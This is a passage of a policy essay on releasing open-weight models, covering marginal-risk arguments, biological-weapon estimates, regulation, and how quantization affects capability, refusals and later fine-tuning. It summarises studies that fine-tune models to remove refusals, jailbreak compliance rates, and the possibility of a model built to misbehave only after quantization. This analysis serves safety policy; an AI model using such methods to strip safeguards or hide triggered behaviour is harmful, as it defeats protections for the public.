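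OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models in its study, so it underestimated their worst case and probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. But it used fairly little training data and simple software tools, so an attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult, and a good score on those does not prove that a novice could complete the whole task.

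OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing gpt-oss. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after the adversarial training, and another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during OpenAI's testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Their release made gpt-oss easier to justify under the relative rule without making it any safer.

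The absolute rule depended on a threshold that outsiders could not see. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, including that OpenAI state clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR also noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so performance on that one test mattered a great deal. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication, though METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

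The proposal in question would have treated gpt-oss differently. It would count the model's refusals as a reason to publish a red-teamed checkpoint, whereas OpenAI gave them no credit and asked what remained after someone had removed them. (The weights that OpenAI published were also mostly in a 4-bit format already.)

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

By 2026 Thinking Machines, another American company, was using a similar test. It sells a service for fine-tuning models and has published two of its own, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was among the most capable models in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models.

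Thinking Machines staff tested both models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to use it in realistic settings. They also tried ordinary harmful requests, including some in 17 languages and some with images and audio. Four outside organisations then looked for problems. Scale AI covered general misuse, Handshake AI conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests.

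The fine-tuned versions gave no new help with those tasks and remained comparable to other open-weight models. In its account of the decision, the company reports these findings without scores, so they are harder to check than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in open models that customers will want to fine-tune. It was frank about the limits of safety tuning, however, writing that refusals cannot be "a durable safeguard" once the weights are public.

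Thinking Machines also asked whether a model no more capable than its rivals might be easier to misuse. Inkling's ability to handle images, or the ease of customising it, could in principle enable more people to cause a known type of harm. The same question applies to quantized copies, which more people can run at home, so a developer that compares only capability scores will miss part of the release's effect.

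### The argument from marginal risk

Both companies relied partly on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already possible. A would-be hacker can already download several capable models, search the web and buy criminal software. If a new model would help this hacker only slightly more, withholding it would prevent little additional harm. By this reasoning, the developer should publish the model if doing so would substantially benefit everyone else.

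A closed model such as o3 is a poor substitute for downloadable weights, because its owner can monitor users and cut them off. OpenAI could reasonably use o3 to judge how dangerous a given level of ability was, but only the open models were evidence of what an attacker could already obtain without supervision. Even an open model may be a poor substitute if it is too large for most people to run.

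Then the developer has to show that its model adds little. Equal scores are weak evidence if the tests are noisy or leave out what attackers find hardest. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their margins of error were several points wide, and that their tests did not measure other differences, such as how easily someone could fine-tune each model and how often it made things up.

Before deciding to publish a model that adds little danger, a developer also needs to estimate the benefits. Both the dangers and the benefits should be measured against what is already public, but a developer can easily do this only for the dangers. If three similar models are already free to download, a fourth adds little risk, but it may also add little to research.

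The deepest problem is that small additions accumulate. Imagine a test of dangerous ability on which the best public model scores 50, and suppose that models become seriously dangerous at 65. Developers regard a gain of 3 points as insignificant because it is within the margin of error. Five of them publish in turn, each comparing its model with the best one then available:

50 → 53 → 56 → 59 → 62 → 65

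Each developer can truthfully report that it has not significantly advanced the state of the art, yet together they have raised publicly available capability from a tolerable level to a dangerous one. If each release may beat the best public model by *d*, then after *n* releases the best public model can score *s*₀ + *nd*, where *s*₀ is the starting score, and with enough releases this passes any fixed line, however small *d* is.

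Wallace and colleagues warned of this in the gpt-oss study and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. A developer could instead keep comparing new models with the one that scored 50, so that it could use the permitted 3 points only once. But if a competitor published a model at 60, the fixed comparison would stop the developer from releasing a model at 55, even though people could already download a stronger one.

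DeepSeek's levels deal with part of the problem. An L1 model has to be weaker than the best open model, so publishing it cannot raise the maximum capability of open models if the measurements are right. A model that would raise the maximum belongs in L2 or L3 and needs a red-line analysis. However, competitors can also raise it. Once someone else has published a model that scores 65, DeepSeek can classify its own 64-point model as L1 and publish it under the lightest rule, even though 64 is just below the level at which models become seriously dangerous.

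Defenders of the relative rule can answer that one developer's restraint would not have stopped the sequence. If the third developer had kept its 59-point model private, the fourth might have published one. Restraint works only if most developers practice it, and no single government can impose it on all of them because there are leading open-weight developers in both China and the United States.

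They can also reply that the danger line rises as software companies fix flaws and banks and hospitals learn to detect new kinds of attack. If better defences raise the line by 3 points between releases, it stands at 80 when the best public model reaches 65, and the original gap of 15 points remains. Thinking Machines makes a version of this argument and suggests giving defenders access to a model before its public release. The reply is plausible for software, where a company can patch millions of computers in a day, but weaker for biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

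### The biological case for withholding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterward, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the biological danger if a model that actually had this ability became free to download. He put it at about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, compared with a world in which such models stayed behind well-guarded APIs.

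Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is an expected value, and in most years the actual number would be close to zero. He reasoned that Covid-19 killed around 30 million people and that open weights at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics deadlier than Covid. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people want to start a pandemic.

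If a life is valued at 1 to 10 million dollars, 100,000 deaths a year cost 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large, since open weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent beyond what the same model would contribute through an API. On this calculation, a developer should withhold the weights.

Yet Greenblatt didn't think people worried about AI takeover should campaign against such releases. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent and thought open weights would reduce it by helping outside researchers study safety and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought this benefit probably outweighed even 100,000 deaths a year. He still called publishing such a model a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to take, and he wouldn't campaign for it either.

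His defence of release thus depends heavily on an unusually high estimate of takeover risk. He accepts that the trade would probably not make sense if people could expect governments and companies to manage future AI competently, or if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Anyone who thinks takeover unlikely can accept his figures for biological risk and conclude that developers should withhold the weights.

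One commenter doubted the research benefit, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, a developer could withhold its largest model without hindering safety research much, though Greenblatt expected researchers to move to somewhat bigger models over time. Another commenter argued that terrorists already have many cheap ways to cause mass harm and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists but thought a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his estimate.

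Above this level of biological ability, Greenblatt expected open weights to do more harm than good once models could speed up the development of better AI methods by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He held the same view, less firmly, about models that could significantly accelerate the development of new biological weapons. For models at the lower level, he favoured partial measures, such as leaving virology out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thought strict checks on customers who order synthetic DNA could remove most of the danger at this stage.

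Companies that publish weights make a less dramatic case against prohibition. Thinking Machines, like Howard, fears concentration, but of the knowledge of how to train and use AI. DeepSeek mentions academic research, economic growth, letting outsiders inspect a model, and letting organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers. Like Howard's objection, these benefits are a stronger argument against banning all capable open models than against withholding one with an exceptional ability to help make weapons.

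### Where the law stands

No major government has required models to pass a test for harmful capabilities, like those OpenAI and DeepSeek use, before developers publish the weights. Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on training compute.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the threshold, but these rules don't forbid Meta from publishing its weights.

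In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a US rule that would require companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a company could have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish its weights. The administration was trying to control theft and transfer without restricting open science. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

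The NTIA's advice on open models has lasted longer. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the US government monitor them rather than restrict them for the time being, because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It proposed that officials collect more evidence, assess it against indicators of risk and act if the danger grew. This put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas DeepSeek's L3 rule puts it on the developer that wants to publish.

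### What a GPT-3.5 line would withhold now

By 2026 the public could download models far beyond GPT-3.5. In April DT Next's *AI Hegemony* reported that a preview of DeepSeek V4, which DeepSeek intended to publish, wrote code significantly better than every other open-source system in tests by Vals AI, which tracks AI performance. It still trailed the best American models, but the gap was narrowing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July and planned to release its weights soon after. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria suggested that China might be closer than Americans had thought to a model like Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance.

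Even the older gpt-oss models show how far the threshold has fallen behind. Against GPT-3.5's 70.0 per cent on MMLU, OpenAI recorded 90.0 per cent for gpt-oss-120b when it let the model reason at length before answering, and 85.3 per cent for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. With the shortest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-20b still scored 80.4 per cent. (On translations of the test into other languages, the same setting averaged 67.0 per cent, so a rule based on the translated version would have let it through.)

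A developer that adopted the GPT-3.5 threshold in December 2026 would have to withhold almost every new general-purpose model, except some very small ones. A relative rule would clearly allow these models, since DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Thinking Machines have all published stronger ones. An absolute rule would also allow most of them, unless tests revealed a specific danger. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek's announcement, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released another open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

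Such a threshold would also stop some useful work. OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that check whether content breaks a written safety policy. Outsiders can build similar tools from gpt-oss only because OpenAI published its weights, even though the model scores well above GPT-3.5.

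## What quantization removes from a model and what it keeps

How much quantization weakens a model, and whether it changes which requests the model refuses, depends on the rounding method, the number of bits and the model itself.

### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization software first divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64. For each group it chooses a scale, which is the gap between neighbouring values that the copy can represent. It divides every weight in the group by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores the whole numbers along with the scale. When someone runs the model, the software multiplies each whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back. If *w* is the original weight, *s* the scale and *q* the stored whole number, the approximate weight *ŵ* is

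*ŵ* = *s* × *q*, where *q* = round(*w* / *s*).

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes a common 4-bit format that allows whole numbers from −8 to 7. Suppose a group holds four weights: 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.70. Dividing by a scale of 0.1 turns −0.70, the largest in magnitude, into −7, which is within that range.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
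|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.03 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 | 0 |

Nobody can work out the original weights from the stored numbers. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes a 3, so the 3 in this group could have started as 0.26 or 0.34. Converting the copy back to a 16-bit format makes the file larger, but the weight is still 0.3, not the original 0.31.

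No error in this group can exceed half the scale, or 0.05. Each extra bit roughly halves the scale, which by Kurt's approximation cuts the average squared error to a quarter. One unusually large weight can make the rounding much less accurate for the rest of its group. If the last weight were −7.0, the scale would have to be about 1.0 and the other three weights would round to zero. Small groups limit this effect to a few weights. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text through the model and use the results to choose rounded values that change its calculations as little as possible.

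The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, not counting the quantization scales. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a format whose scales and offsets add half a bit per weight, which would bring the 4-bit file to about 39 gigabytes.

Quantization software may also keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports measured averages of 5.24 bits per weight for the "4-bit" copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model, and 2.79 for the "2-bit" copy. A release rule that specifies a number of bits should therefore use the measured average rather than the label.

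Running a model takes more memory than storing it. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), peak memory use for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 148.2 gigabytes at 16 bits to 53.6 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### Accuracy at each number of bits

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison and covers more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It compares the 16-bit originals with two 8-bit formats and one 4-bit format. On a standard suite of tests, the 8-bit copies kept 99.75 per cent of the original score on average and the 4-bit copies 99.36 per cent. On a harder suite, the 4-bit copies kept 96.1 per cent for the smallest model and 98.9 per cent for the largest.

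Studies from 2026 extend the range downwards. Kurt tested 13 formats of Llama-3.1-8B made with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. *Any-Rate* (2026) compares rounding methods on Qwen2.5-3B, and *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) covers several very small models. Ferrara reports results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The scores below are percentages and can be compared only within a row, because the tests differ.

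| Model and tests | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, standard suite | 86.8 | 86.2–86.9 | 86.8 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard suite | 74.1 | 73.6–74.3 | 73.1 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Kurt's five tests | 69.5 | – | – | 65.5–68.8 | – |
| MobileLLM-1B, eight tests | – | – | 61.2 | 55.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, eight tests | – | – | – | about 51 | 22.5–39.3 |
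| Qwen3.6-27B, MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 94.7 | – | 95.2 | – | 93.4 |

Small models lose most of their usefulness between 3 and 2 bits. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored between 35 and 41 per cent at 3 bits and below 4 per cent at 2 bits with every quantization method tested. The worst 2-bit version did little better than guessing on several of the multiple-choice tests. A 2.5-bit version fell in between, with an average score of 47.5 and a GSM8K score of 24.6. MobileLLM-1B scored 41.6 at 2 bits, below the 43.5 scored at 3 bits by a model from the same family with an eighth as many parameters.

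An average benchmark score can hide large losses on particular tasks. Kurt's most compressed 3-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost more than nine points on GSM8K but less than one on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GSM8K problems require multi-step calculations, which give a small error more chances to change the answer than a single multiple-choice question does.

The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model held up much better, though its "2-bit" copy actually used 2.79 bits per weight. *Towards Green AI* (2026) also reports that larger models tolerate 4-bit rounding better than smaller ones, and suggests that they have more redundancy to absorb the errors. This is a problem for the proposal to weaken models above a capability threshold by publishing only quantized copies, because those models are often large and rounding tends to remove less from them.

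The number of bits alone doesn't determine how much performance a quantized model loses. On the Finnish health records, Llama-3.1-70B scored 95.3 per cent at 16 bits, 92.1 at 4 bits and only 65.1 at 8 bits. Since the 4-bit copy did well, the loss at 8 bits must have come from the way the software rounded or ran the model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports losses of mostly 1 to 4 per cent, but an 8-bit copy of Microsoft's Phi-2 lost 17 per cent at judging whether film reviews were positive. One of Kaya's GPTQ conversions failed so badly that he excluded it.

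A quantized model can keep its scores while its answers change. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 5.42 bits, scored between 97.6 and 100.5 per cent of its original results. Matching the original model's probabilities for each next word takes more bits.

### How training affects the damage

The results so far mostly concern models that someone rounded after training had finished. This is the cheapest method, and developers usually try it first. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models to find out what makes it more harmful. They fitted the increase in the model's prediction error, *δ*, with the formula

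*δ* = *C* × (*D*^*a* / *N*^*b*) × e^(−*P*/*c*),

where *D* and *N* are again the numbers of training tokens and parameters, *P* is the number of bits after rounding, and the other letters are positive constants. The damage rises exponentially as bits are taken away, and it also rises when a developer trains a model of the same size on more text. Kumar and colleagues suggested that longer training packs more information into the weights, so that disturbing them costs more. Beyond some point, extra training could make the rounded copy worse than if the developer had stopped earlier.

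The earlier experiments used at most 26 billion tokens, and later work on much longer training runs points to a cause of the damage from rounding other than the amount of data. Rounding may therefore not become a steadily stronger restriction as developers use more data. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and training runs of up to 15 trillion tokens.

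For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens of training. It rose sharply only when the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers normally do this towards the end of training to improve the final model.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a small model on different amounts of text, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate fell, the rounding damage was similar in every case. They argue that Kumar and colleagues had mistaken an effect of the learning-rate schedule for an effect of data. Their evidence covers far larger models, although the fully controlled experiments were still small. They also found that averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the damage from rounding. Developers can therefore partly control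 how much damage quantization does, and a company that wants its models to run cheaply will try to reduce it.

A developer can also train a model to tolerate rounding, which is called quantization-aware training. The model makes its predictions with rounded weights while the software keeps and adjusts a more precise copy of each weight. The weights gradually settle at values that still work after rounding. This training helps most when each weight has very few bits, but the results depend on the method. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) compared four ways of training LLaMA-3.2 3B for 2-bit weights, and their average scores on five tests ranged from 45.8 to 56.9 per cent.

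Kumar and colleagues describe a model trained this way as if it had fewer parameters. Its effective size is

*N*_eff = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*/*γ*)),

where *γ* is a constant that measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. With many bits, the exponential term is close to zero and the model keeps nearly its full effective size. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea for models with very few bits per weight. Reducing precision thus works somewhat like publishing a smaller model, though the comparison concerns general prediction and doesn't identify which knowledge the model loses.

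Ferrara's most compressed Qwen model, at 1.13 bits per weight, scored 87.7 per cent on MMLU-Redux, against 94.7 for the 16-bit original. A rule allowing publication at "2 bits or fewer" could therefore let through a very capable model. Ferrara describes the compressed model as part of a separate family built for low precision throughout, so the result doesn't mean that a developer can safely round an ordinary model to one bit.

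The meaning of "full precision" also varies. *Towards Green AI* uses 32-bit originals as its baseline, while Kurtić and colleagues use 16-bit ones. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues described a shift from 16-bit towards 8-bit training, with chips for 4-bit arithmetic expected to follow. When a developer trains a model for a low-bit format, as OpenAI did with most of the weights in gpt-oss, there may be no better public copy. The training software may have kept higher-precision weights, but the developer never optimised the model to run on them. It would then be unclear which weights a rule to withhold full-precision weights covers, so the rule should name the format and the checkpoint.

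### What happens to refusals and bias

Quantization can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests with little loss of text quality, so the general quality checks that developers often treat as evidence of safety can miss the change. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with their originals or the least compressed versions available. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, both at 4 bits.

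The worst case was a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by more than eight. A developer checking only for a drop in quality would have approved it. But in Q4_K_M, llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than three points, according to the language model Kadadekar used as a judge. A second judge model relabelled about 11,000 answers without changing any of the nine verdicts, but no person checked them. No tested model had more than about 7 billion parameters.

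Ferrara's larger Qwen model kept refusing harmful requests at every level of compression, declining 97.9 per cent at 16 bits and 97.7 per cent at 1.13 bits. It also kept choosing unbiased answers on a multiple-choice test. But when Ferrara asked open-ended questions in eight languages, an independent judge model found stereotypes in about a quarter of the answers. One prompt asked for advice about student and middle-aged tenants who were late with the rent, without asking for any generalisation about either group.

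It is less clear that rounding caused this. Ferrara didn't run the open-ended test at 16 bits, so there is no uncompressed baseline. The independent judge found stereotypes at a nearly flat rate, in 23.8 per cent of answers at 5.24 bits, 26.7 per cent at 2.79 bits and 26.6 per cent at 1.13 bits. A smaller judge from the Qwen family gave much lower rates, which rose with compression from 4.2 to 7.8 per cent. Both judges also found more bias at 2.79 bits than at 5.24 on a different set of open-ended prompts. Ferrara calls the increase provisional. The firmer finding is that tests of refusal and multiple-choice bias miss bias in open-ended answers, which users will encounter.

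To explain why refusals might survive when other behaviour changes, Ferrara treats rounding as random noise in the model's choice between two replies. If the model prefers one reply by a margin *m*, and the noise has typical size *σ*, the chance that rounding reverses the choice is

Φ(−*m*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit doubles *σ*. A refusal with a margin of six times the noise has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reversal, which rises to about 1 in 740 after the loss of one bit. If the margin only equals the noise, the chance rises from 16 to 31 per cent. Safety tuning directly rewards refusals and so may give them wide margins, while nobody has trained the model as hard to avoid stereotypes in ordinary advice. This could also explain why some of Kadadekar's small models lost their refusals, if their margins were narrow to begin with.

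Kaya tested whether quantization noise acts as if it were random and found that it did not in two small models. He recorded most of his plan before collecting the relevant data, and compared each 4-bit copy with its original on the same prompts. In one test, he supplied the first eight tokens of a reply that complied with a harmful request, then let the model continue. A judge model rated Qwen2.5-3B's continuations harmful 18.0 per cent of the time at 16 bits and 24.2 per cent at 4 bits. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33).

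Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. It complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying) at 16 bits and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the lower compliance rate is not clearly an improvement. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

Kaya then added artificial errors to the 16-bit models, equal in size to the real rounding errors. In the four-weight example, the real errors are −0.01, +0.02, +0.03 and 0. Shuffling them would assign the same errors to different weights, and reversing their signs would give weights of 0.32, −0.14, 0.04 and −0.70. Copies with shuffled or random errors shifted in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the signs also reversed the estimated effect, though neither reversal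 was significant by itself. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one copy to the next.

Very small rounding errors sometimes changed how often a model complied with jailbreaks. With only half the rounding error that quantization causes, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate fell by 5.8 points, although the probabilities it gave to ordinary text hardly changed. Q4_K_M, the llama.cpp format that did well in Kadadekar's tests, did not shift compliance in either of the two affected models. That is a reason to prefer it, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies in that format after further checks. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after someone else quantizes it.

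A quantized copy therefore needs its own safety evaluation. The original's results are a reasonable first guess for an 8-bit copy, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in its overall rate after correction for multiple tests. They are a poor guide at 4 bits and below, where refusals can rise or fall in ways that quality scores do not reveal. Evaluators should run the original and the copy on the same prompts and compare overall rates, because even Kaya's 8-bit copies received different verdicts on 3 to 10 per cent of individual prompts. They should also include harmless requests, to identify a copy that has merely become more reluctant to answer.

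In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara argues that evaluation reports should name the precision tested and include open-ended answers in several languages. A developer that publishes only one quantized copy can at least test the exact file people will download. If someone else converts that file to another format, the new copy has its own rounding errors, and the developer's results may no longer apply.

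## Whether a quantized checkpoint is harder to repurpose

If a developer publishes only a 4-bit copy of a model, nobody can reconstruct the original weights exactly from it. The proposal's third premise is that the copy is also harder to repurpose for harm. If so, the difficulty must lie mainly in retraining, because most abilities survive rounding to 4 bits and anyone who runs the copy gets them.

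### The case for the premise

Training changes weights in very small steps. In the earlier four-weight example, where the scale is 0.1, the copy stores the first weight as 3, which stands for 0.3. If a training step raises that weight by 0.0001, the new value, 0.3001, is rounded to 0.3 and stored as 3 again. The weight would have to pass 0.35 before the stored number changed. That is a distance of 500 such steps, but if the software rounds after every step, the stored number is still 3 after all 500. Real models tend to have smaller weights and finer gaps between stored values, but a single step is still tiny compared with a gap.

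*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stated that the quantization methods then available worked for running a model but broke down during training. Training directly in 4 bits still takes special care. To approach 16-bit accuracy, the recipe in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) includes stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random, with the odds set so that the average equals the original value. Rounded this way to one decimal place, 0.3001 would become 0.4 once in a thousand times and 0.3 otherwise.

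Another obstacle arises after training: someone who has fine-tuned a model at 16 bits and wants a small file has to round it again, which can undo part of the training. NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) measured this on gpt-oss-20b with two harmless tasks, reasoning in languages other than English and answering safe questions that the model tended to refuse, such as how to make a fire.

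| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning in other languages | Answering safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| As released, 4 bits | 16% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, 16 bits | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to 4 bits | 89% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned with simulated rounding, 4 bits | 100% | 97% |

Rounding erased only 10 of the 83 points that training had gained on the first task, but 39 of the 68 gained on the second. These losses are the best measured support for the premise. But the last row shows that quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding, avoids almost all of them. A user with enough memory can also skip the second rounding and run the 16-bit version.

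### Why adapters avoid the obstacle

An adapter leaves the stored numbers alone, so their coarseness doesn't matter to the training. For one block of a quantized model, the calculation is

*y* = Q(*W*)*x* + *BAx*.

Here *x* is the block's input and *y* its output, both lists of numbers. Q(*W*) is the block's quantized weights, and *B* and *A* are the adapter's two thin matrices. The software temporarily unpacks Q(*W*) to 16 bits for the calculation, then adds the adapter's contribution. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which the software keeps at 16 bits. If the stored weight represents 0.3 and the adapter contributes 0.0001, the block computes as if the weight were 0.3001, although no file contains that number.

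Dettmers and colleagues introduced this combination as QLoRA and used it to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's original LLaMA. Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of that model took more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or about 12 bytes per weight. QLoRA needed less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional graphics card. Part of the saving came from a 4-bit format whose 16 values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. Quantizing the scales as well saved about another 3 gigabytes. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights took up about 5 gigabytes and the adapter only 26 megabytes.

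To test whether rounding the weights reduced performance, Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters on 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four LLaMA models, using two sets of training data. The 16-bit versions averaged 53.0 on MMLU, and the 4-bit versions averaged 53.1. A simpler 4-bit format scored about a point lower.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" did not show that QLoRA matched full 16-bit fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, for models of 33 or 65 billion parameters. On T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning scored 62.0 on a test of following instructions and QLoRA scored 60.9. A 16-bit adapter scored 60.7, so this small loss apparently came from using an adapter rather than from quantization.

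In the best-known result, Dettmers and colleagues trained the quantized 65-billion-parameter model for 24 hours on one GPU to produce Guanaco. As judged by GPT-4, Guanaco's answers to 80 prompts scored 99.3 per cent as high as ChatGPT's, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 Turbo, so by this measure one day's training had brought a quantized model close to the proposal's threshold. ChatGPT did very slightly better on a larger set of 953 prompts. Guanaco also scored only 62.2 per cent on MMLU, compared with 70 for GPT-3.5, and Dettmers and colleagues warned that chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy.

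QLoRA later became an ordinary research tool. *Resource-Efficient & Effective Code Summarization* (2025), for example, applied it to models that describe what code does. NVIDIA's results for gpt-oss also show that a 4-bit release can be a good starting point for fine-tuning, since the pass rates rose from 16 and 30 per cent to nearly 100. OpenAI has published no 16-bit original, so outsiders cannot test how one would have done with the same training.

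People with more hardware can skip adapters, convert the copy back to 16 bits, and train all the weights in the usual way. The conversion takes very little calculation for gpt-oss's format, because the scales are powers of two. *QATFactory* (2026), which describes software for quantization-aware training, notes that unpacking such a weight "requires only an exponent shift". The conversion does not restore the detail lost to rounding, but training can begin without it. Training can change a weight that starts at 0.3 by 0.0001 as easily as one that starts at 0.31.

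### What happened to models released at low precision

Several capable models have reached the public only in low-bit form, by accident or by design. They show what people do when full-precision weights are unavailable.

In January 2024, a model called miqu appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). The file was a quantized, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Users soon asked Mistral for the 16-bit weights, and one guessed in the discussion *Might consider attribution* that the leaker had only the quantized file.

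The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu, the quantized copy, equalled or beat Mixtral in most of the first tests by users, and beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. XAGI Labs' newsletter *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* reports a score of 74 on MMLU, four points above GPT-3.5. These were hobbyists' tests, but they leave little doubt that a quantized copy alone can put a model above the proposed threshold into public hands. Miqu is weaker evidence about retraining. The newsletter mentions talk of a 16-bit version, but nobody seems to have published a careful measurement of what was lost in converting or fine-tuning the copy.

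The timetable for gpt-oss is clearer. OpenAI released the models on 5 August 2025, and hiyouga (2025), the developer of an open-source fine-tuning program, added support for them that day. A day later the developer told a user that the program could also train all the weights, not just an adapter. By 8 August Unsloth (2025), a company that makes fine-tuning software, had published 16-bit conversions. Adapters trained with Unsloth's 4-bit method at first ran only in Unsloth's own software. Unsloth then added a command that unpacks the base model and merges the adapter into a 16-bit file. NVIDIA published its method for returning to 4 bits on 28 August. The low-bit format therefore delayed fine-tuning by about a day at most, though the more awkward problem of getting back to a small file took about three weeks to solve.

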